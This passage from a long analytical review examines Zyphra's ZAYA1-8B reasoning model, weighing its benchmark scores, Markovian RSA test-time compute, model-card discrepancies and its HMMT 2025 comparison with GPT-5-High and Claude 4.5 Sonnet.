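By the measure above, generating 5.5 million tokens with ZAYA1-8B takes as much computation as generating 113K with DeepSeek-V3.2, or about 190K if the output step is counted. ZAYA1-8B probably used more computation than DeepSeek-V3.2 to outscore it on this benchmark, since five large models that Hu and colleagues tested on Apex, another very hard set of mathematics problems, averaged between 33K and 60K tokens. Washbourne and colleagues describe the setting as a test of the model's limits and do not recommend it for normal use.

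### How much of the gain a simple vote would give

Zyphra did not compare Markovian RSA with a majority vote that uses the same amount of compute. This is the most important missing test, because a majority vote is simpler, needs no special training and can greatly improve mathematics scores by itself.

Results for the related methods suggest how much. In the RSA experiments, voting gave 83% of RSA's gain over a single attempt on AIME and 38% on HMMT. Hu and colleagues took a vote over 16 attempts from their starting model, which used about 773K tokens per problem and raised its HMMT score from 75.4 to 85.9. That is 60% of the gain they got from PaCoRe with a similar number of tokens, and on AIME the share was about half. Adding more attempts hardly helped, and voting over 256 scored only 84.7 on HMMT. Part of PaCoRe's lead over voting may come from the extra RL, since the votes used the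 model from before that training.

If voting gave ZAYA1-8B between 38% and 83% of its 6.9-point gain on HMMT, the model would score about 85 to 88. This is only a rough guess from other models, but it suggests that combining traces adds just a few of those 6.9 points beyond what voting would.

Washbourne and colleagues also left a matched comparison with RSA for future work. They show that using tails makes the prompts much shorter, but they don't show whether whole traces would give better answers. The closest substitute is the test of 8K tails, in which passing on more text brought no benefit.

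No independent test of Markovian RSA appears to have been published, but other researchers have continued to test RSA, its main component. *SPIRAL* (2026), which trains models to search for solutions and combine them, used RSA with eight traces per round and four in each prompt. It found a large gap between using computation this way and letting a model write longer traces.

A more critical test comes from Farmanfarmaian (2026), in *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* When a model reads several solutions and then answers correctly, it may have combined them, picked the best one, or ignored them and solved the problem again. Farmanfarmaian gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 sets of four solutions to AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025 problems, and compared its answers with those from a fresh attempt that saw only the problem. The table gives the accuracy in percent:

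| Correct solutions in the set | After reading the set | Fresh attempt | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5 | 27.7 | 0.0 |
| One | 67.2 | 43.0 | 15.6 |
| Two or more | 88.7 | 59.7 | 96.0 |

When all four solutions were wrong, the model was less accurate after reading them than when it started from scratch. It also wrote only about 1,700 tokens on average, compared with 8,300 for a fresh attempt. When at least two were correct, reading them helped a lot, but a simple vote did at least as well. Combining had its clearest advantage over voting when exactly one solution was correct, though its lead over a fresh attempt in that case was not statistically significant.

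The experiment used one round, shortened solutions and a small model that had not been trained to combine them, so the numbers do not transfer directly to ZAYA1-8B. Still, the result for sets in which every solution was wrong may explain the poor scores at an 8K budget. If most tails come from attempts that had not found the answer, the model could do worse with them than without them.

It also affects how to interpret one of PaCoRe's results. Hu and colleagues found that their model got better during training at reaching the right answer from a set of entirely wrong ones, and they took this as evidence of genuine synthesis. Farmanfarmaian's model did this 15.5% of the time, but it would have done better without the set. Showing that a model builds on wrong solutions would also require showing that it does better with them than with the problem alone. Zyphra has not published that comparison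 for ZAYA1-8B.

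## Scores from a single attempt

Most people who run ZAYA1-8B will get one answer per question, without using Markovian RSA. Washbourne and colleagues tested the finished model this way against three open-weight models they consider its peers and against six larger ones. Scores are percentages, and parameter counts are in billions.

| Model | Active / total | AIME 2026 | HMMT 2026 | LiveCodeBench-v6 | GPQA-Diamond | MMLU-Pro | IFEval | τ² |
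|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ZAYA1-8B** | 0.76 / 8.4 | 89.1 | 71.6 | 64.8 | 71.0 | 74.2 | 85.6 | 36.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | 4 / 4 | 79.0 | 53.6 | 54.9 | 66.1 | 74.3 | 86.8 | 52.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 / 4 | 84.5 | 63.6 | 55.8 | 76.2 | 79.7 | 89.8 | 82.1 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 4 / 8 | 50.3 | 32.1 | 54.2 | 57.4 | 70.2 | 88.5 | 37.7 |
| Arcee-Trinity-Mini | 3 / 26 | 59.6 | 36.9 | 33.3 | 46.8 | 70.6 | 62.0 | – |
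| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B | 3 / 30 | 90.1 | 75.5 | 64.6 | 75.1 | 78.9 | 92.8 | – |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 32 / 32 | 78.9 | 50.6 | 58.3 | 59.6 | 75.8 | 93.2 | – |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Think | 3 / 80 | 90.2 | 79.3 | 67.8 | 76.7 | 82.6 | 88.5 | – |
| Intellect-3 | 12 / 106 | 86.3 | 72.3 | 66.8 | 74.6 | 82.3 | 81.2 | – |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 6 / 119 | 86.4 | 70.6 | 57.9 | 77.2 | 81.6 | 84.0 | – |

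MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice exam questions from many academic subjects. IFEval tests whether the model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. In τ² (tau-squared), the model plays a customer-service agent who talks to a simulated customer and uses software tools to solve the customer's problem.

### Mathematics and code

ZAYA1-8B beats all three of its peers on AIME, HMMT and programming. It leads Qwen3.5-4B, the strongest peer in both contests, by 4.6 points on AIME and 8.0 on HMMT. Each contest has about 30 problems, so ZAYA1-8B solved one or two more on AIME and two or three more on HMMT. IMO-AnswerBench provides better evidence because it has 400 olympiad problems, all with short answers. ZAYA1-8B scored 59.3 on it, compared with 51.6 for Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 and 48.7 for Qwen3.5-4B.

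Models are also less likely to have memorized answers to the 2026 contests. *USA* (2026), a paper on training AI agents, describes the HMMT 2026 problem set as a fresh test for models whose training data predates the contest. ZAYA1-8B's pretraining data predates it, because Zyphra had published the base model by November 2025 and the contest took place in February 2026. Zyphra has not said when it collected the data for SFT and RL, so some of that data could date from after the contest.

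The programming score lacks this protection. The LiveCodeBench problems that Zyphra used date from February to May 2025, months before it began pretraining. Alibaba released Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 in August 2025, so the published solutions had less time to enter that model's training data. This difference could explain some of ZAYA1-8B's 9.9-point lead over it.

### Knowledge, instructions and tools

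Outside mathematics and code, Qwen3.5-4B scores higher than ZAYA1-8B, by 5.2 points on GPQA-Diamond, 5.5 on MMLU-Pro and 4.2 on IFEval. On IFBench, which has harder instructions, it leads 59.2 to 52.6. ZAYA1-8B has the lowest IFEval score of the four small models, though all four are within about 4 points of each other.

The results for style are mixed. ZAYA1-8B scored 73.0 on EQBench, a test of emotional understanding, while its three peers all scored about 80. On Creative Writing v3, it scored 63.0, ahead of Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 (58.6) but well behind Qwen3.5-4B (72.9) and Gemma-4-E4B (83.8). Claude 3.7 Sonnet graded both tests, so these scores depend partly on one model's judgment.

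Tool use is ZAYA1-8B's clearest weakness. Its score on τ² was less than half of Qwen3.5-4B's. On BFCL-v4, which tests whether a model calls the right software functions with the right inputs, it scored 40.5, behind both Qwen models (49.7 and 45.2) but ahead of Gemma-4-E4B (31.7).

Washbourne and colleagues expected this. They included some tool use and software engineering examples in SFT but had no RL stage for multi-turn tasks, which they left to future releases. The explanation is plausible, since RL barely raised the τ² score. Size is unlikely to be the obstacle, because Qwen3.5-4B scored 82.1 with half as many parameters.

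A small model also has limited room for facts. *VibeThinker-3B* (Zhang, 2026), the report on another small reasoning model, proposes that a model can compress reasoning into relatively few parameters but needs many for broad knowledge. The comparison with larger models fits this idea fairly well. Mistral-Small-4 trails ZAYA1-8B on both contests but leads it by 7.4 points on MMLU-Pro.

ZAYA1-8B knows less than Qwen3.5-4B despite having twice as many parameters to store facts in, so its training data is a more likely cause than its size. After pretraining, ZAYA1-8B trained mostly on reasoning traces, and most of its RL rewarded puzzles, mathematics and code. Zyphra hasn't tested whether a broader mixture would have improved the model's knowledge, or how much worse it would have made the model at mathematics.

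### Comparison with larger models

Zyphra claimed in its press release that ZAYA1-8B matches or exceeds Nemotron-3-Nano and Mistral-Small-4. Zyphra's own results don't support the claim about Nemotron-3-Nano, which scores higher on five of the six benchmarks the table reports for both models. ZAYA1-8B leads only on LiveCodeBench, by 0.2 points. The two models are close in mathematics, with gaps of 1.0 point on AIME and 3.9 on HMMT, but Nemotron-3-Nano leads by 7.2 points on IFEval and by more than 4 on both knowledge tests.

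The claim about Mistral-Small-4 holds for mathematics, code and instruction following (IFEval), but not for knowledge. The leads on IFEval (1.6) and the mathematics benchmark HMMT (1.0) are small.

Of the other larger models, Qwen3-Next-80B beats ZAYA1-8B on all six benchmarks and Arcee-Trinity-Mini loses to it on all six. ZAYA1-8B beats Intellect-3 on AIME and IFEval but trails it on the rest. It beats OLMo-3.1-32B-Think by 10 points on AIME and 21 on HMMT, although OLMo uses about 40 times as many parameters for each token.

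### How Zyphra ran the tests

Zyphra ran all the tests in the table itself, except for Qwen3.5-4B's LiveCodeBench score, which comes from Alibaba. It used one evaluation program for every model. One advantage is that the models get the same problems and grading, which is often not the case when developers compare scores from different reports.

Readers must also trust how Zyphra ran its competitors' models. A model that runs out of tokens before finishing its reasoning usually gets no credit, and Zyphra has not published the length limits for each benchmark. Zyphra used the sampling settings that each developer recommends, including the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. For ZAYA1-8B, the temperature was 1.0 for mathematics, knowledge and instruction following, and 0.6 for code, tool use and style.

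The scores for mathematics, LiveCodeBench, GPQA-Diamond and τ² are averages over repeated attempts, but most of the others, including MMLU-Pro and IFEval, come from a single run.

### Where the report and the model card disagree

Zyphra published slightly different results in the technical report and on the model card. Washbourne and colleagues give the same scores for ZAYA1-8B in both places on mathematics and knowledge, but several others changed. The largest differences are:

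| Model and benchmark | Technical report | Model card |
|---|---|---|
| ZAYA1-8B, τ² | 36.3 | 43.1 |
| ZAYA1-8B, BFCL-v4 | 40.5 | 39.2 |
| ZAYA1-8B, LiveCodeBench-v6 | 64.8 | 65.8 and 63.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, HMMT 2026 | 53.6 | 60.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, AIME 2026 | 79.0 | 77.5 |

(The card has two tables, each with its own LiveCodeBench score for ZAYA1-8B. With the lower one, Nemotron-3-Nano leads on all six benchmarks.)

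With the higher τ² score, ZAYA1-8B would rank third among the four small models instead of last, ahead of Gemma-4-E4B. It would still be 39 points behind Qwen3.5-4B, so it is weak at this kind of task whichever score is right.

The HMMT discrepancy matters more for Zyphra's main claim because it reduces ZAYA1-8B's lead over Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 from 18.0 points to 10.8. ZAYA1-8B still ranks first, and its 8.0-point lead over Qwen3.5-4B is the same in both versions.

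Random sampling can't account for a 7.2-point change, because with 64 attempts at each of about 30 problems, chance should move the average by roughly one point. Something about the test must have changed, such as the settings, the length limit or the grading. A higher length limit alone probably doesn't explain the change, because it should have raised the AIME score too, and the card's AIME score is lower.

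Sampling settings may explain the changes in ZAYA1-8B's own scores, which differ noticeably only in code and tool use. For these two areas, the technical report describes limiting each choice to the 20 most likely tokens, while the model card recommends no such limit. Changes to the released files are not the cause. Zyphra reorganized the model's weights in June 2026 and, as Ttimms notes in *NVFP4 W4A4 quants for the pre-refactor architecture (ZAYA1-8B-legacy)*, moved the original version to a separate page. Washbourne and colleagues list the same scores on that page as on the current card.

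A lead of 4 or 5 points in a company's tables is weak evidence if the same company can get results 7 points apart for the same model on the same contest. This applies to ZAYA1-8B's lead over Qwen3.5-4B on AIME and to its deficits against Nemotron-3-Nano in mathematics. Its lead on IMO-AnswerBench and its deficit on τ² are more reliable.

### Which parameter count to compare

In Zyphra's website post, Washbourne and colleagues claim "frontier intelligence density per active parameter". ZAYA1-8B has far fewer active parameters than the 4-billion-parameter Qwen models, which need three to five times as much computation per token, but it has twice as many total parameters.

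Practitioners sometimes estimate the dense model that a mixture of experts should match by multiplying the active and total counts and taking the square root:

√(0.76 × 8.4) ≈ 2.5 billion

Including the embedding in both counts gives √(1.29 × 8.84), or about 3.4 billion. This rough rule suggests that comparing ZAYA1-8B with 4-billion-parameter dense models is reasonable, and perhaps slightly unfavourable to it. Beating them in mathematics is therefore a good result, and trailing Qwen3.5-4B in knowledge is less surprising.

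The right measure depends on whether the user is shorter of memory or computation. Memory is usually the limit on a laptop or phone, which favours the Qwen models. A company serving many users at once cares more about computation, which favours ZAYA1-8B.

The computation needed for an answer depends on its length as well as the computation per token. Zyphra does not report how many tokens each model used in these tests. If ZAYA1-8B used three times as many as Qwen3.5-4B, most or all of the advantage from its lower computation per token would disappear.

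Having few active parameters doesn't guarantee speed either. *ZAYA1 8B ROCmFP4 GGUF* (2026), a user's description of a compressed copy of the model, reports about 25 tokens per second on one machine. It attributes about 37 of the 42 milliseconds per token to fixed delays that didn't depend on the size of the weights. Skipping one of CCA's convolutions roughly doubled the speed. The convolutions have only about 13 million parameters, so the delay probably comes from immature software and could shrink.

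The choice of measure matters less when the other model has more active parameters and more total parameters. Nemotron-3-Nano has about four times as many active parameters as ZAYA1-8B and nearly four times as many in total, yet it is only slightly better at contest mathematics. Mistral-Small-4 has about eight times as many active parameters and fourteen times as many in total, and does no better in mathematics. These comparisons support Zyphra's efficiency claim better than the ones with Qwen, which favour ZAYA1-8B only on computation.

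### Tests by users

No independent organization appears to have published a full set of scores for ZAYA1-8B. The most informative outside test is a small one by t-timms, in *ZAYA1-8B NVFP4 W4A4*, who compressed the model's weights to about 4 bits each and ran it on a consumer graphics card. t-timms gave it 24 questions from GPQA-Diamond and stopped its reasoning at a fixed number of tokens, forcing it to answer:

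| Reasoning limit (tokens) | Correct | Finished reasoning before the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 45.8% | 1 of 24 |
| 5,000 | 45.8% | 2 of 24 |
| 12,000 | 62.5% | 9 of 24 |

Even with 12,000 tokens, the model finished its reasoning on fewer than half of the questions. t-timms found that it scores close to random guessing in standard test programs because it doesn't reach an answer within their usual limits. Running the model with a short response limit will therefore probably give much worse results than Zyphra's.

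t-timms attributes the remaining gap to Zyphra's 71.0 to the limit on reasoning rather than to compression. That may be right, but the test cannot establish it. With only 24 questions, the margin of error on 62.5% is almost 20 points either way, and t-timms did not report the uncompressed model's score at the same limits.

Users have also found gaps in everyday knowledge. In a Hugging Face discussion started by amarosnithe, *What on earth did you guys do*, the user phil111 asked the model for the six main characters of *Friends* and of *The Big Bang Theory*, and the actors who played them. The model left the actors out of both lists. It called Joey Tribbiani of *Friends* "Joey Ribisi", and its list for *The Big Bang Theory* included Stephen Hawking and two invented names. It gave the correct first year for both shows.

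phil111 concluded that the model was "grossly overfit" and knew less than models with 1 billion parameters. amarosnithe replied that Zyphra had built a specialist and that trivia was beside the point. Two questions are too few to rank models, but the errors are consistent with the benchmark results: MMLU-Pro covers academic subjects, so a score of 74.2 says little about popular culture.

A model is normally called "overfit" when it does well on its training problems but badly on new ones of the same kind. ZAYA1-8B's scores on the 2026 contests are evidence against that, subject to the caveat about its later training data, so "narrow" is a better description. Omitting the actors is a more serious fault than inventing names, because following a two-part instruction requires no knowledge of television.

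### Standing in December 2026

Within six weeks of ZAYA1-8B's release, a smaller model had overtaken it in mathematics and code. The Chinese company Sina Weibo released VibeThinker-3B in June 2026, a dense model with 3 billion parameters. The table uses the single-attempt scores that each developer reported:

| Benchmark | ZAYA1-8B | VibeThinker-3B |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 89.1 | 94.3 |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 59.3 | 76.4 |
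| LiveCodeBench-v6 | 64.8 | 80.2 |
| IFEval | 85.6 | 93.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 71.0 | 70.2 |

Each company ran its own tests, and they may have used different LiveCodeBench problems. Still, the leads of 15 to 17 points on code and IMO-AnswerBench are too large to attribute confidently to such differences. According to The Decoder's *Sina's open model VibeThinker-3B aims to show reasoning compresses well*, VibeThinker-3B also solved 123 of 128 problems on the first try in programming contests held after its training had ended, so it could not have memorized them.

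VibeThinker-3B has similar weaknesses. Its GPQA-Diamond score is far below those of large models, and Raschka points out in *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training* that its developers did not train it to use tools. But it takes up about a third as much memory as ZAYA1-8B at the same precision. ZAYA1-8B's remaining advantage is that it needs less computation per token. It uses about a quarter as many parameters for each token as VibeThinker-3B by Zyphra's count, or somewhat under half as many if the output step is included.

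Other developers have tried to make up for a small model's limited knowledge by training it to look things up, which ZAYA1-8B was not trained to do. *ZGCM-1* (Ren, 2026) describes a dense model with 7 billion parameters that combines long reasoning with tools, and reports that it is competitive with much larger models on several tests of mathematics and web search.

Users with more memory can run much stronger models. Willison (2026) reported in August that Qwen 3.8 27B, which has about three times as many parameters as ZAYA1-8B, scored 52 on the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. That was one point behind GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters.

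The largest open-weight models have little room left to improve on AIME 2026, a mathematics contest. In a comparison published in November, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists scores of 97.1 to 99.2 for three of them. On GPQA-Diamond, a science test, the eight models it compares scored between 87 and 93.5. ZAYA1-8B is 8 to 10 points behind the three models on AIME 2026 and 16 to 22 points behind the eight on GPQA-Diamond.

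## The HMMT 2025 comparison with Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5-High

Zyphra's boldest claim about ZAYA1-8B is that, with Markovian RSA, it beats two closed models on HMMT 2025, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-5-High. In the website post, Washbourne and colleagues gave the scores as "(89.6 vs 88.3)", with only one score for the two competitors.

### Where the 88.3 comes from

The 88.3 is GPT-5-High's score. In the technical report, Washbourne and colleagues credit it to a comparison table in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its own model of that name. Their own table has no row for Claude. DeepSeek's does, and it gives Claude 4.5 Sonnet 79.2, so any account that gives Claude 88.3 is mistaken. By these figures, ZAYA1-8B leads Claude by 10.4 points and GPT-5-High by 1.3. (By coincidence, 88.3 is also ZAYA1-8B's own single-attempt score on AIME 2025,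 which makes the number even easier to misplace.)

The table puts the claim in context. The ZAYA1-8B scores are Zyphra's and the others come from DeepSeek. "HMMT 2025" means the February contest.

| Model | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **ZAYA1-8B, Markovian RSA** | 91.9 | 89.6 |
| **ZAYA1-8B, single attempt** | 88.3 | 82.7 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 87.0 | 79.2 |
| GPT-5-High | 94.6 | 88.3 |
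| Kimi K2 Thinking | 94.5 | 89.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93.1 | 92.5 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 95.0 | 97.5 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 beats ZAYA1-8B on both contests, and GPT-5-High beats it on AIME by 2.7 points. With equal weighting, GPT-5-High averages 91.5 across the two contests and ZAYA1-8B averages 90.8. Zyphra's claim is true only of HMMT, where GPT-5-High scored lower than it did on AIME.

### The lead over Claude 4.5 Sonnet

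ZAYA1-8B beats Claude 4.5 Sonnet on this contest even without Markovian RSA, scoring 82.7 in a single attempt against Claude's 79.2. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) independently measured 67.5 for Claude with its reasoning mode on in *MathArena*, which would put ZAYA1-8B 22 points ahead with Markovian RSA and 15 ahead without it.

The HMMT result is meaningful for a model that anyone can download, but contest mathematics was one of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's weaker areas. Claude trailed GPT-5-High by 7.6 points on AIME 2025, and its rating on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, was 1480 to GPT-5-High's 2537. Claude did much better on other kinds of work. DeepSeek reports that it scored 83.4 on GPQA-Diamond, 88.2 on MMLU-Pro and 84.7 on the tool-use test τ². In Zyphra's tests, the finished ZAYA1-8B scored 71.0, 74.2 and 36.3 on the same benchmarks. Different companies ran these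 tests, but that alone can't explain a 48-point gap on τ².

### The lead over GPT-5-High

Balunovic and colleagues list 30 problems for the February 2025 contest, so each problem is worth 3.3 points. ZAYA1-8B's 1.3-point lead over GPT-5-High is about two-fifths of one problem. On average, ZAYA1-8B got 26.9 problems right and GPT-5-High got 26.5.

They also measured 88.3 for GPT-5-High, from four attempts at each problem, or 106 correct answers out of 120. DeepSeek may have taken its figure from them. They estimate the margin of error with a standard formula, in which *p* is the share of correct answers and *n* is the number of answers:

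margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = 1.96 × √(0.883 × 0.117/120) ≈ 5.7 points

GPT-5-High's score could therefore plausibly lie anywhere from about 83 to 94, and 89.6 is well inside that range.

A hard problem set lowers the scores of both models that take it, so Balunovic and colleagues compare models with a paired test. They repeatedly swap the two models' results at random and check how often a gap as large as the real one appears. Grok 4 scored 92.5 on this contest, 4.2 points above GPT-5-High, but the test could not establish that Grok 4 was better. A gap of 1.3 points is even less likely to pass such a test, unless the two models got nearly the same problems right and wrong.

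Several other models also beat GPT-5-High on this contest in MathArena's tests, all in single attempts. They include GPT-5-mini, OpenAI's smaller version, which scored 89.2, and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, which scored 90.0. But GPT-5-High had the highest average of all the models over four contests, so its sixth place on HMMT looks like a weak result on one exam, where ZAYA1-8B was one of several models to beat it.

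ZAYA1-8B's own score is also less certain than it looks. The last round of Markovian RSA produces 16 answers to each problem, or 480 for the contest, so 89.6% corresponds to 430 correct answers. All ten scores that Washbourne and colleagues published for their AIME and HMMT settings match a whole number of correct answers out of 480. Only about half of all percentages with one decimal place would match, so Zyphra probably ran each setting once.

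As they point out, averaging over many answers makes the score less sensitive to one unlucky attempt, but the 16 answers are not independent because the model wrote them all from the same small pool of earlier attempts. If most of that pool supports a wrong answer, most of the 16 may be wrong together. Suppose this makes six of the 30 problems all-or-nothing, with an even chance of either result. The contest score in a given run would then typically land about 4 percentage points above or below its average.

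The two models appear to have been about level on this contest. That is still impressive for a model as small as ZAYA1-8B, but 30 problems are too few to justify the word "exceeding".

### Differences between the tests

The tests behind the two scores in the claim differ in more than the model. Zyphra measured its 89.6 on a checkpoint from before the last, behavioral stage of RL, not on the downloadable model. Washbourne and colleagues argue that this stage targeted chat and style, not mathematics. That is plausible, since the LiveCodeBench score barely changed, but they give no HMMT 2025 score for the downloadable model.

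More importantly, GPT-5-High answered each problem in a single attempt, writing about 16,000 tokens according to *DeepSeek-V3.2*, while ZAYA1-8B wrote about 740,000 tokens per problem across 48 attempts. The comparison is therefore between ZAYA1-8B with a method for combining attempts and GPT-5-High without one. GPT-5-High would probably also gain from such a method, though neither company has published that test. When each model gets a single attempt, GPT-5-High leads by 5.6 points.

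The result also depends on the setting that used the most compute in Zyphra's HMMT tests. ZAYA1-8B scored 87.1, slightly below GPT-5-High, with the lower-compute setting that Zyphra recommends for ordinary use, which has a budget of 16,000 tokens per attempt.

Scores for the same model on the same contest can also vary widely between testers. The first column of scores below lists the figures that Zyphra or DeepSeek published, including some they took from other developers.

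| Model | Zyphra's or DeepSeek's table | Balunovic and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-High | 88.3 | 88.3 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 82.5 | 82.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 79.4 | 76.7 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 79.2 | 67.5 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507 | 83.9 | 71.7 |

Two of the five scores differ by about 12 points. Length limits, sampling settings and the way a program reads the final answer can cause such gaps. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a later paper from the MathArena team, warns that these details can make a model score well below its real ability, and describes checking developers' own results before publishing a different number. GPT-5-High's score of 88.3 appears in two places. But the PaCoRe researchers, whose method resembles Markovian RSA, reported 93.2 for GPT-5 on this contest, which would put it 3.6 points ahead of ZAYA1-8B.

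Zyphra could remove most of these doubts by running GPT-5-High and ZAYA1-8B through its own evaluation program, with the same problems and grading. It did this for the open-weight models in its main tables, but not for the closed ones.

### Computation per problem

Zyphra's defence of giving its model so many attempts is that each token is cheap. Writing a token takes about two operations per active parameter. *DeepSeek-V3.2* gives the average length of that model's answers on HMMT 2025 as 19,000 tokens, so the two totals are

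ZAYA1-8B: 2 × 0.76 billion × 740,000 ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁵ operations

DeepSeek-V3.2: 2 × 37 billion × 19,000 ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁵ operations

By this count, ZAYA1-8B used about a fifth less computation than DeepSeek-V3.2 and scored 2.9 points lower. But Zyphra's figure of 0.76 billion leaves out the output step. The table shows the effect of including it. The table also adds DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, an experimental version that DeepSeek trained only on reasoning data and allowed to write longer answers.

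| Model and setting | Tokens written | Active parameters (billions) | Operations (10¹⁵) | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZAYA1-8B, 16K budget | 440K | 0.76 | 0.7 | 87.1 |
| ZAYA1-8B, 40K budget | 740K | 0.76 | 1.1 | 89.6 |
| The same, with the output step | 740K | 1.29 | 1.9 | 89.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19K | 37 | 1.4 | 92.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 27K | 37 | 2.0 | 99.2 |

With the output step included, ZAYA1-8B used about a third more computation than DeepSeek-V3.2. It used almost as much as Speciale, which solved the equivalent of three more problems.

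These totals still leave out two large costs. In the two combining rounds, ZAYA1-8B also had to read up to 512,000 tokens of earlier reasoning, which adds up to 0.8 × 10¹⁵ operations. The other cost is attention. In ZAYA1-8B, comparing a new token with one earlier token, together with that token's share of the averaging that follows, takes

8 heads × 128 numbers × 4 operations × 40 layers ≈ 164,000 operations.

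When a token attends to about 9,300 earlier tokens, attention takes as much arithmetic as all 0.76 billion active parameters. Traces in the headline runs averaged about 15,000 tokens, and most followed a prompt with up to 16,000 tokens of earlier reasoning. The average token therefore attended to roughly 18,000 others, and attention added about 2.2 × 10¹⁵ operations. Including the active parameters and the output step, ZAYA1-8B used around 5 × 10¹⁵ operations in total.

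Attention also adds to DeepSeek-V3.2's computation, but the model's design limits how much. A small component that takes little compute scans the earlier text and selects 2,048 tokens, and full attention covers only those. DeepSeek-V3.2's total computation would have to more than triple to reach ZAYA1-8B's, so ZAYA1-8B probably used more computation per problem.

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish parameter counts, so nobody outside those companies can do the same calculation for the two models Zyphra named. ZAYA1-8B generated 46 times as many tokens as GPT-5-High. If computation is estimated by multiplying tokens by active parameters, ZAYA1-8B used less only if GPT-5 has more than 35 billion active parameters, or more than 60 billion if the estimate includes ZAYA1-8B's output step.

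Prices offer another rough check. Balunovic and colleagues paid an average of $4.83 to run GPT-5-High once through a whole contest and $0.21 to run GPT-OSS-120B, which scored 0.4 points higher on HMMT 2025 than ZAYA1-8B with Markovian RSA. At 740,000 tokens per problem, ZAYA1-8B would write about 22 million tokens over the contest, so a provider would have to charge about one cent per million tokens to match GPT-OSS-120B's $0.21.

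### Whether the model had seen the problems

The February 2025 problems and their answers were public for months before Zyphra finished pretraining. The unnamed datasets Zyphra trained on could have included them as web pages, reasoning traces from a stronger model, or RL problems. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5-High also came out after the contest, so memorization could have raised their scores too, though there was less time for the problems to enter their training data.

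One memorized problem that the model could not otherwise solve would add 3.3 points, more than twice its lead over GPT-5-High. Two or three such problems would not erase its lead over Claude.

One way to look for memorization is to compare results on an old contest with results on a new one. ZAYA1-8B's single-attempt score fell from 82.7 on HMMT 2025 to 71.6 on HMMT 2026, a drop of 11 points. On AIME it rose slightly, from 88.3 to 89.1. (The 2025 scores are for the pre-behavioral checkpoint and the 2026 scores for the finished model, but if the last stage of RL had damaged the model's mathematics, the AIME score should have fallen too.)

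If memorization explained the drop, we would be more likely to see it on AIME, which is better known and has more widely available problems. Balunovic and colleagues searched the web for earlier versions of the 2025 problems and found similar ones for eight AIME problems but only one HMMT problem. They also compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 contests, using human results to adjust for changes in difficulty. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher than expected on AIME 2024, a strong sign of memorization, while the discrepancy on HMMT was much smaller.

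A simpler explanation is that HMMT was harder in 2026. The best check would be whether other models' scores fell by a similar amount. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 97% on both AIME and HMMT in 2026, but we can't tell from near-perfect scores how much harder HMMT became for weaker models.

The drop in a model's score from AIME to HMMT within the same year offers another comparison. The table compares ZAYA1-8B with every other model that scored between 86 and 91 on that year's AIME, in MathArena's 2025 results and Zyphra's 2026 results.

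| Year | ZAYA1-8B: AIME minus HMMT | Other models: average | Other models: range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5.6 | 6.3 (10 models) | −1.7 to 19.2 |
| 2026 | 17.5 | 13.8 (4 models) | 10.9 to 15.8 |

The gap for other models was about 7.5 points wider in 2026, which suggests that HMMT became harder relative to AIME. ZAYA1-8B's gap widened by 11.9 points. That leaves about 4 points unexplained, or a little over one of the 33 problems MathArena uses for the 2026 contest. However, the two years involve different models, and the 2025 gaps vary so much that those 4 points could easily be chance. The evidence therefore doesn't show that ZAYA1-8B memorized HMMT 2025 problems, but it could still have memorized one or two, which would be enough to reverse the order of ZAYA1-8B and GPT-5-High.

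A newer contest, such as HMMT's November 2025 tournament, would have been a better test. That tournament took place around the time Zyphra published the base model, so its problems are much less likely to be in the pretraining data. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports scores on it of 81.7 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 89.2 for GPT-5-High and 90.2 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Zyphra has not published a ZAYA1-8B score for the November tournament or a Markovian RSA score for HMMT 2026.

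### How far the leading models had moved on

GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet both date from 2025, and neither was its developer's best model by May 2026. By then, OpenAI had also released GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. On HMMT 2025, Gemini 3.0 Pro had reached 97.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale 99.2 by the end of 2025, both in single attempts. LLM Stats' *HMMT 2025*, a page that collects scores from developers, lists GPT-5.2 Pro at 100%.

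The contest had therefore stopped distinguishing between the strongest models before Zyphra used it in its headline comparison. *Beyond Benchmarks* concludes that AIME and HMMT are now useful mainly for evaluating smaller models and measuring the effect of new methods. Both uses suit ZAYA1-8B. The model gained 6.9 points from Markovian RSA, measured on the same checkpoint with the same evaluation program. That gain is better evidence about Zyphra's work than a 1.3-point lead over another company's older model.

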